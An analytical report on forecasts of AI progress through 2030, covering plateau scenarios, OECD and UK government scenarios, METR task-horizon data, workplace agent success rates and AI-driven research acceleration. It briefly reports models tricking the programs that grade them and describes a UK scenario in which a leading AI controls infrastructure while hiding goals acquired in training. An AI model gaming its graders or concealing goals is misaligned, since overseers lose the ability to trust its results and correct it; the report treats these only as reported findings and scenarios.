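ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to figures from the test's makers quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

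Results on these puzzles partly support Sutskever's complaint about generalisation and partly weaken it. When the same organisation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it, but the best models scored under 1% despite strong scores on earlier tests. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version. Models still start far behind people on unfamiliar kinds of problem, but developers can now close much of the gap within months.

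### The "Plateau" scenario and the events of 2026

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios for testing policy, without estimates of how likely they are. One of them, "Plateau", describes stagnation in detail. In it, developers run out of good data, synthetic data disappoints, agents get lost in long tasks and investors lose patience. Enough of the scenario's dates have passed to compare it with what has happened.

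| Step in "Plateau" | What happened |
|---|---|
| A European company almost matches the leaders by the end of 2025 | No European company came close |
| The largest public models use over 100 times GPT-4's training compute by mid-2026 | Unconfirmed; the largest known run used about 25 times |
| Reinforcement learning and similar training take most of the compute | Yes, more than half |
| Coding agents become routine in software teams by mid-2026 | Yes |
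| Models learn to trick the programs that grade them | Yes, and METR's reviewers still have to look for it |
| Cheaper open models spread | Yes; Marcus blames Chinese ones for price wars |
| A lack of investment prevents larger training runs by late 2026 | No; OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling |
| Capabilities level off by late 2026 | No; progress sped up |

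The scenario was right about much of the technology. Companies did come to rely on reinforcement learning, and models did exploit flaws in the grading. But it was wrong about the outcome, because progress accelerated. A critic who points to these weaknesses today therefore needs to explain why they will soon cause stagnation when they have not so far.

In early 2027, the scenario's leading company stakes everything on a training run with five times more compute than any public model. In one ending, the new agent is only slightly more reliable, AI shares crash and many start-ups fold, but people keep using cheap, familiar AI tools. In the other, the run succeeds and rapid progress resumes, so even a real plateau could be brief.

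### How to recognise a real stall

The claim that deep learning had hit a wall by 2025 has proved wrong, as has the suggestion that generative AI would never earn much revenue. The narrower claim that pretraining alone would not be enough has proved more accurate. Reasoning models succeeded by adding to pretraining, although OpenAI's steeper loss curve in 2026 suggests that pretraining could still bring larger gains than seemed likely after GPT-4.5. It remains unclear whether gains will spread to work that is hard to check, whether models will become reliable, learn on the job and understand the physical world, and whether generative AI will be profitable.

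A stall would be easy to distinguish from the current trend over the next year. If the task time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in 12 months. At the pre-2024 rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow a little over threefold. Growth of less than twofold would be a sharp break from both. Flat results from several companies over two generations of models would be strong evidence of a stall, but one disappointing model would not be enough, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed. Researchers would also need new tests with longer tasks, since scores on an old test level off once models can solve nearly all of it.

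The cause would matter as much as the stall itself, and each route to stagnation should leave different traces.

| Cause | Spending and compute | Pretraining loss | Abilities on new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Both keep growing | Stops falling, or falls without making models more useful | Flat at several companies |
| Input slowdown | Spending may grow, but compute grows more slowly | Falls more slowly, as the scaling law predicts | Slower gains |
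| Funding retreat | Spending falls first, and compute growth slows later | Falls more slowly after a delay | Slower gains after a delay |
| Deliberate slowdown | Companies or governments announce limits | Depends on what they limit | Public models may improve less than those inside companies |

A drop in funding could take a long time to affect test scores. In Bank of America's survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI infrastructure companies to announce a spending cut within six months. But data centres take one to two years to build, and companies would probably finish many of those already under construction, so models could keep improving into 2028 even if investors gave up on AI in 2027.

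## Government scenarios that exclude neither a plateau nor an acceleration

The forecasts so far each favour one pace of progress. Some government bodies argue instead that the evidence is too weak to choose between a plateau, steady progress and rapid acceleration, so planners should prepare for all three. The OECD made this case in February 2026, and the UK government published its own scenarios in June.

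### The OECD's four paths to 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four paths AI could take, based on evidence up to October 2025. The team reviewed research, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics.

| Path | The best AI systems in 2030 | How this could happen | Historical parallel |
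|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About as capable as in 2025; they need a lot of human help with tasks that take people hours | Current methods reach their limits, compute or data run short, investment collapses, or policy stops development | The speed of airliners, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | The easy improvements run out and investors see lower returns | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
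| Progress continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only general direction | Larger training runs or new methods keep bringing gains | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at most or all cognitive tasks | Breakthroughs and AI's own help with AI research add to existing trends | The falling cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

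The OECD also scores AI on nine abilities, from language to physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. If progress stalled, the best systems of 2030 would have the same scores. If it accelerated, they would score 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the other two, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

Progress could also be uneven, so each path has two variants. In one, AI gets better at problems such as coding and mathematics but at little else. Epoch AI found the recent speed-up mainly in those two fields, which is as consistent with this variant as with general progress. In another, AI becomes good at planning and creative work but still can't retain what it learns on the job.

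The nine specialists mostly expected something between the slowing path and the continuing one, but they had little confidence in their predictions and all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI could surpass people by 2030, while others doubted it would match them even within decades. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four paths, but they give no probabilities and so don't claim that the four are equally likely.

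### The arithmetic behind the paths

To make the paths concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate the task time horizon. For software they start from GPT-5, which could complete 137-minute tasks half the time and 26-minute tasks 80% of the time. (One passage in their paper gives 217 minutes instead of 137, probably a misreading of METR's "2 hours and 17 minutes". Their table has 137, and their published results match it.) They use a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019, and a different rule for each path:

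- **Stalls:** the task time horizon stops growing at twice its starting value.
- **Slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the first takes seven months, the second 9.1 and the third 11.8.
- **Continues:** every doubling takes seven months.
- **Accelerates:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes seven months, the second 6.3 and the third 5.7.

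The table applies these rules from the end of October 2025, which reproduces the OECD's published software figures for 50% success.

| Path | 50% success, January 2027 | 50% success, mid-2030 | 80% success, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 8.5 hours | 58 hours | 11 hours |
| Continues | 10 hours | 585 hours | 111 hours |
| Accelerates | 11 hours | Off the scale | Off the scale |

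Small choices can have large effects by 2030. Starting from GPT-5's release in early August 2025 adds just under three months to the projection, but it raises the 80% figure from 111 hours to about 150 on the continuing path and from 11 hours to 12 on the slowing path.

The OECD also makes some of these tasks look shorter than they are by counting 24 hours in a day. It gives the 585 hours as 24 days, but a person working 40 hours a week would need more than 14 weeks. The continuing path, which the paper describes as AI that can do about a month of human work, therefore implies projects of more than three months. The "2 days" it gives for the slowing path is also more than a working week.

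Hobbs and colleagues stop the calculation at one month of round-the-clock work, because they think the measure is no longer useful beyond that. On the accelerating path, AI passes this limit at 50% success in early 2029. The doublings then keep getting shorter, and an endless series of them fits into a fixed time:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

The formula therefore gives an infinite task time horizon in August 2031. That date depends on the 10% speed-up per doubling, a figure Hobbs and colleagues admit is fairly arbitrary. They calculate that this scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each were 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration.

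The range also varies greatly between fields. In 2025, AI had a 50% chance of driving a car for about an hour and a half without help, and that time had been doubling every 20 months. By 2030, the driving time would be three hours if progress stalled and about a day if it accelerated. On an ordinary computer, AI could manage only tasks of about two minutes, but that length had been doubling every four months. The 2030 range for those tasks is three minutes to more than a month. These estimates use less data than the ones for software.

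### Why early results barely separate the paths

After 15 months, the slowing path has reached 8.5 hours, the continuing path 10 and the accelerating path 11. The continuing path does not reach twice the level of the slowing one until early 2028, but by mid-2030 it is ten times as high. People who agree about all the results so far can therefore make very different forecasts for 2030.

Measurement error makes the early differences even harder to see. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-tested older models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's result rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. That is more than the gap between the accelerating and slowing paths after 15 months, which is only about a third. The new tasks also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty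 from the old ones. Comparing models on the same version of the test avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't show which version better represents useful work.

A plateau at the 2025 level was much easier to check. The OECD's ceiling was 4.6 hours on the old tasks, or twice GPT-5's result, and the equivalent on the new tasks is about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, above both ceilings, in February 2026, the month the OECD published its scenarios.

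By September 2026 the best systems could complete 16-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, which put them ahead of even the accelerating path. That path reaches 16 hours only around the start of 2027, even if it starts from GPT-5's higher score on the new tasks. The systems were ahead mainly because the task time horizon had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The OECD's "continued progress" scenario was a slowdown compared with that trend.

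None of this rules out a later plateau. Hobbs and colleagues allow for progress that stays rapid until 2027 and then stops. But if AI plateaued now, it would still be much better than their stall scenario describes. Applying their rule to the September figure gives a new ceiling of 32 hours, more than half of what their slowing path reaches by mid-2030. Confirming such a plateau would also require better tests, because METR warns that its 2026 task set can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

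### The UK's five futures

The OECD's four paths differ mainly in how capable AI becomes. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, adds what happens to society. It combines six uncertainties and scores each from 1 to 5:

| Future | Capability | Access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
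| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI is equally capable in the first two scenarios. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI share prices fall and firms give AI little freedom to act, so it adds little to economic growth. In Open Frontier, progress slows too, but models that anyone can download almost match the best ones. Businesses adopt them cheaply, and criminals and hostile states use them for frequent cyberattacks.

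In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay in charge of most work, new jobs appear and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace staff, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Even an exact forecast of AI capability in 2030 would therefore not be enough to predict which of these two economies to expect.

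In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system controls critical infrastructure and hides goals of its own that it acquired during training.

GO-Science first chose its futures in 2023, starting from five uncertainties. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. Officials checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. Because this procedure selects for variety, the number of futures with slow progress does not indicate how likely slow progress is.

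The 2026 edition keeps this framework but rewrites all five stories. Compared with GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the version that officials drafted in 2023, it makes several changes:

- Job displacement becomes a separate, sixth uncertainty, because wide use of AI need not destroy many jobs.
- "AI Disappoints" becomes Slow Burn, because GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint outright.
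- "AI Wild West" becomes Open Frontier, and its capability score falls from 3 to 1 so that it represents a slowdown.
- "AI Disrupts the Workforce" becomes Transformation Economy. Its adoption score rises from 3 to 5, because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it.
- Two futures with very advanced AI merge into Take-Off. This makes room for Augmented Growth, which is mostly favourable. The earlier edition deliberately had no such future, because its scenarios leave out any new government policy, and most of the experts consulted thought that policymakers would have to act to limit the risks and secure the benefits.

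None of the UK futures contains a true plateau. A capability score of 1 still means AI well beyond that of mid-2026. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. GO-Science finds that AI will improve further by 2030, although it treats the pace as uncertain. The OECD describes a plateau, but at the level of 2025. A department that tested its plans against both sets of scenarios would not consider a world in which the best AI of 2030 is about as good as that of December 2026.

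The official scenarios also leave out some faster forecasts. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, AI reaches expert level in 2029, and the OECD's main accelerating path describes 2030. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could reach that level before 2028. A planner who takes that forecast seriously would have to shift either official scenario more than a year earlier.

### How far the official assessments are independent

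The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on the OECD scenarios, according to the OECD. The agreement among three official publications that the pace of AI is highly uncertain may therefore be weaker confirmation than it looks.

However, the three documents share people and material. The OECD paper drew on interviews with nine specialists, including Bengio, and members of the Safety Report's writing team also helped with it. GO-Science lists Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among the outside experts it thanks for advice or review. Some of the UK's descriptions of AI in 2030, such as what robots will be able to do, closely follow the OECD's wording. The agreement among the three is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

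### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Neither the OECD nor GO-Science says how likely its scenarios are. One objection is that a government needs some idea of the odds to decide what to spend on each. Suppose a £100 million programme would prevent £1 billion of damage if AI progress accelerated and would achieve nothing otherwise. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. An official who approves the programme on that basis is acting as if the chance were above 10%, even without stating a number.

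Readers may also assign their own probabilities, most easily by treating every scenario as equally likely. Acceleration would then get 25% in the OECD's set and 20% in the UK's, only because the OECD has four scenarios and the UK has five. Splitting the UK's Take-Off scenario into two would raise acceleration's share there to a third without any new evidence.

GO-Science defends its approach by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty. With a risk, such as a house fire, insurers know the possible outcomes and can estimate their frequency from past cases. Under deep uncertainty, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and GO-Science argues that neither more data nor calculation can fix this. A precise probability would give false confidence. GO-Science instead recommends looking for actions that work reasonably well in many futures, and UK departments use the scenarios to test policies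 in this way.

One such method compares the regret of each choice, which is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. The invented figures below show the net benefit, in millions of pounds, of three ways for a ministry to build a computing centre.

| Option | If progress stalls | If progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small centre | 10 | 20 | 130 |
| Centre built in stages | 0 | 90 | 60 |
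| Large centre at once | −60 | 150 | 70 |

If progress accelerates, for example, the small centre brings in £20 million and the large one would have brought in £150 million, so the regret from choosing the small centre is £130 million. Building in stages has the smallest worst-case regret, so an official could choose it without estimating any probabilities.

Someone who does use probabilities would often make the same choice. With these figures, building in stages has the highest average benefit whenever the chance of acceleration is between 12.5% and 50%, so a sceptic who puts it at 15% and an enthusiast who puts it at 45% can agree on the plan. For many decisions a rough range is enough, and the uncertainty does not require refusing to give any number.

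Data can also be more useful than the argument from deep uncertainty implies. New results ruled out a plateau at the 2025 level within months of the OECD's cut-off date. Distinguishing the remaining paths will take longer, but planners can still revise a rough range as results arrive. Stating that range openly, as Todd does for transformative AI, helps guard against false precision.

Comparing regrets still requires a judgement about likelihood, because someone has to decide which outcomes belong in the table. If the ministry left out the column for a plateau, the large centre would have no regret and the ministry would choose it. In this decision, omitting a plateau has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

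## Whether test results show what AI can do at work

Official scenarios differ over how capable AI will be in 2030, and forecasters also disagree about how capable it is now. On METR's tests, the best models succeed about half the time on tasks that take people a day or more. By one estimate, agents inside OpenAI fail one time in five on tasks that take people just 12 minutes.

This gap matters for any forecast that extrapolates test results, as Lifland and colleagues partly do. If AI's performance at work lags behind its test results but improves equally fast, those forecasts are too early by a fixed amount of time. If it also improves more slowly, that amount keeps growing.

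### METR's harder tasks

In early 2026 the best models began to exceed the range that METR's tests could measure well. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

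METR's update of 20 November 2026 added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people much longer. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have 50% task time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and on optimising a score such as running time.

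Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

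METR's human times could be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed attempts, even though someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler allowed for these attempts, the models' results rose by 28–47%.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR overstates how long the tasks take people. The testers didn't know the code, and METR paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. On tasks from METR's own software, METR's engineers were five to 18 times faster than the testers. Witkin also found that nearly a third of the task families he could check had public solutions, which models may have memorised. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which was the half most like real work.

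Most of these faults affect the level of the results more than their growth. Witkin replies that experts would shorten the completion times of long tasks more than those of short ones, which would also slow the measured growth. The stable doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis doesn't rule this out.

Tests can also understate what AI can do. Cotra notes that by early 2026 agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game. These jobs would take people weeks or months, far longer than any task time horizon measured by then. Both came with very precise specifications, so how clearly a task is defined may matter as much as its length.

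### Tasks that OpenAI's staff give to agents

Most workplace tasks have no such specification. OpenAI reported in November 2026 on the tasks its researchers give to agents. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

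In September, OpenAI described how it measures its agents' success. An AI system classifies each session as a success or a failure, and OpenAI uses an estimate of how long a person would need as a proxy for difficulty. The analysis leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. This probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because they tend to be weakest at work with no clear result.

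Staff also choose which tasks to delegate and have little reason to hand over ones that seem hopeless, which raises the success rate. But OpenAI found that they delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would lower the rate. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate how much the agents improved.

In the September data, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs correcting every few hours can't replace the person who corrects it, though it can save a lot of time.

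Researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so these amounts are a better measure of how much its staff use agents than of what the work is worth.

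### Naam's comparison of tests with work

Ramez Naam's criticism of fast forecasts rests on these figures and on similar ones from Google. His main comparison has three steps:

1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Convert the score into a task time horizon at 80% success, using the relationship between the index and METR's results.
3. Divide by the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside the company.

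For models matched to the workplace data, Naam gets a ratio of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He also estimates that the best model available on 1 September 2026 should have managed 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

Naam blames the gap between test results and real work on how researchers build tests. They need tasks that a computer can score as a success or a failure, so they pick clear-cut ones and leave out the messier ones that real work involves. He also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

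If the gap stayed constant over time, it would delay a forecast by one doubling time for each factor of two in its size. The table includes a 15-fold gap, which comes from a different estimate of the test result.

| Tests ahead of work by | Delay if AI doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if AI doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times | 14 months | 27 months |
| 33 times | 18 months | 35 months |
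| 133 times | 25 months | 49 months |

At the recent pace, even a 133-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about two years. Naam's claim about growth therefore weakens the forecasts of fast progress more than his ratios do.

### Why 50% and 80% success give such different pictures

In test results for September 2026, the best models succeeded 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, which are about a fifth as long. The ratio was similar for GPT-5 a year earlier.

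In OpenAI's workplace data, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% task time horizon of a little over two hours. That is about 11 times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, a ratio about twice as large as in the September test results. The workplace horizon is about one-seventh as long as the test horizon at 50% success and one-fifteenth as long at 80%.

One likely reason is that short tasks at work often fail for reasons unrelated to their length. The instructions may be vague, the agent may lack access to a file, or the task may have no solution. Suppose that when every task is possible, an agent completes half of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, and its success rate falls with task length along the type of curve METR uses. The table shows how its success rates change if some tasks of every length are impossible.

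| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% task time horizon | 80% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | Zero |

If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the 50% figure falls by less than a third and the 80% figure by three-quarters, even though the agent is as capable as before.

The 12-minute figure may also be unreliable. If OpenAI's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than its two-minute ones, as Fithian found with METR's, a small change in the success rate could move the 80% figure from 12 minutes to three or to 30.

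The better measure depends on the job. A 50% success rate may be enough when a computer can check the result and a failed attempt has only minor consequences, but even 80% may be too low when a person has to find the mistakes.

### How well the objections hold up

Naam considers three objections: that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure, that some workplace tasks are impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the data.

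The index seems to produce test results that are too high. Naam's 26.7 hours is for 80% success in September, but METR found in November that the best public models reached 27 hours at only 50% success, though on a new set of tasks. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of three hours at 80% for September. Using that figure, the gap is still large, but it shrinks from 133 times to 15 for OpenAI and from 177 to 20 for Google.

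Impossible tasks could explain much of the remaining gap, since METR's tasks mostly have known solutions. Naam could fairly reply that impossible and badly explained tasks are part of real work, but people fail at them too, and a comparison between AI and people has to count those failures. The objection is weaker against the claim that the gap is growing. A constant share of impossible tasks would cut the internal figure by the same proportion every month, so the share would have to rise to explain the growth, perhaps because staff were delegating vaguer work.

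On the third objection, Naam points out that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on the company. He considers this irresponsible. The public evidence only weakly supports the idea of a large lead. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June and found results consistent with progress that was roughly on trend. The model solved some software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic has since released newer models.

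A fourth possible explanation is that METR's testers were new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers work with theirs every day. If people who know the code are five to 18 times faster, a task that takes a METR tester three hours would take them between 10 and 36 minutes, a range that includes OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes. The two sets of results might then reflect much the same AI ability, measured against people who work at different speeds. This is speculative, because the speed difference comes from a few tasks in one organisation's code, and OpenAI's times are estimates that may not be for someone who knows the code.

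OpenAI's figures also complicate the claim that AI improves more slowly at work. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did on the September tests, the task time horizon doubled about every 3.8 months, close to METR's 3.6. With a steeper or flatter curve, the estimate ranges from about three months to nearly five. But Naam finds that the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly at the same company over an overlapping period.

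Both can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while the causes of failure on short ones persist. In that case, the rate of improvement in the fast forecasts is about right for work that tolerates failure and far too high for work that doesn't. But it is too early to conclude that progress at work is slow, because the slow growth at 80% covers only four months. METR's trend implies little more than one doubling in that time, and the figure itself may be unstable.

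### Trials with software developers

Trials that time people working with and without AI avoid the problem of choosing a test. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

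The best models at the time already had a 50% success rate on 50-minute tasks in METR's tests, so models could do well on tests without helping experts work on their own code. One reason is that work has to meet standards that automatic scoring doesn't check. METR reported in a March 2026 note that project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used coding test.

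The 2025 result is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up trial that more recent models make developers materially faster, but that this kind of trial no longer gives a reliable number. Some developers refused to take part, and some who did take part held back tasks on which they expected AI to help. Both probably made the measured speed-up too low.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a misleading measure of productivity. Suppose a developer can do three tasks one after another in two hours each, for a total of six hours. If the developer instead runs agents on all three at once and finishes everything in three hours, each task takes an hour longer, but the developer gets twice as much done per hour.

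METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design. Participants all had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody has to work without AI, people have less reason to refuse to take part. However, the pilot compares two models, not AI with unaided work, and its single task has a clear numerical score, which makes it the kind of work AI is already best at.

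Surveys cover a wider range of work but rely on people's impressions. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect is this large, and the developers in the 2025 study had been wrong even about whether AI helped or hindered them.

### Measurements that would settle the disagreement

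The two sides differ over the level of AI's ability at work and over its growth, and each needs a different measurement.

To measure the level of AI's ability at work, a company could pick tasks at random from its staff's ordinary work before anyone decided whether AI was suitable for them. Employees who know the code would do some of the tasks and agents would do the others. Reviewers would then judge the results without knowing whether a person or an agent had produced them. Counting the employees' failures would show how many tasks are impossible, and timing the employees would give a common measure of task length for people and AI. If agents still reached 80% success only on tasks that take these employees 12 minutes or less, Naam would be right about the level.

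To measure growth, the company could save a few hundred of those tasks, with their original files and instructions, and run each new model on them. The tasks would stay the same, so a change in what staff delegate could not affect the result. If the 80% task time horizon on this fixed set doubled about every four months, the case for fast forecasts would be much stronger. If it barely moved over a year while test results rose eightfold, extrapolating from tests would be a mistake.

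Companies would also have to report how often a person intervened, and Anthropic would have to publish figures comparable with OpenAI's. For work that is hard to check, reviewers could find out six months later whether anyone had used the results.

Long tasks are the most expensive to measure. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. AI companies can measure such tasks more easily because their staff already do them routinely.

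## Whether AI will speed up its own development

If compute grows more slowly after 2028, as Todd and Epoch AI expect, progress will probably slow too, unless AI systems do enough research to make up the difference. The fast forecasts for 2027 also rely on AI helping to build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Forecasters disagree about how strong this effect is and whether it could keep speeding up progress without more compute. If it could, the result would be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

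### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages, each of which could be weak for its own reason:

1. Better models supply more research labour. A model that writes an experiment in an hour can save a researcher a day or two. It saves much less if a person still has to choose and check every experiment.
2. More labour adds to total research effort, which also depends on compute for running experiments. If chips are scarce, extra ideas just wait in a queue.
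3. More effort yields better models. The yield shrinks as researchers use up the easy improvements.

This loop involves only software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes it from loops in which AI also improves chip technology or expands the industry that makes chips. Those would take longer to get going because they require physical construction.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

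Suppose AI does all the research and compute is fixed. Let S be software quality, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let E be all the research effort so far. Let r be the number of times S doubles when E doubles:

S ∝ E^r

To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips also do twice as much research per month. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

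2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.25 the factor is 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. At r = 0.8 the factor is 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19% longer. The table starts from an assumed first doubling time of six months.

| r | Time per doubling | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 13% shorter each time | 23 months | 35 months |
| 1 | Constant | 30 months | 60 months |
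| 0.8 | 19% longer each time | 44 months | 148 months |

A modest change in r is the difference between three years and twelve. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model had a median factor of 1.2, close to the value in the bottom row, though it counted only improvements in research judgement.

The formula generously assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research effort, even though twice as many researchers usually get less than twice as much done. It also assumes that r stays constant, that software quality has no upper limit, and that each improvement starts helping with research immediately.

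In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord examines the last assumption. At r = 1.25 the times add up to a finite total, so the formula predicts infinite software quality after 46 months. Ord shows that this requires the time needed to go once around the loop to shrink towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took three months, software quality could still grow extremely fast but would never become infinite. Ord also points out that models like this one describe growing efficiency, which makes it possible to run more AI researchers of the same ability, though smarter ones could achieve more.

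### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, there was little evidence from inside the companies about how much AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, is the most detailed so far. METR had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of roughly 2.5 people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to those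 models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
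| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make a lasting change in that rate more likely.

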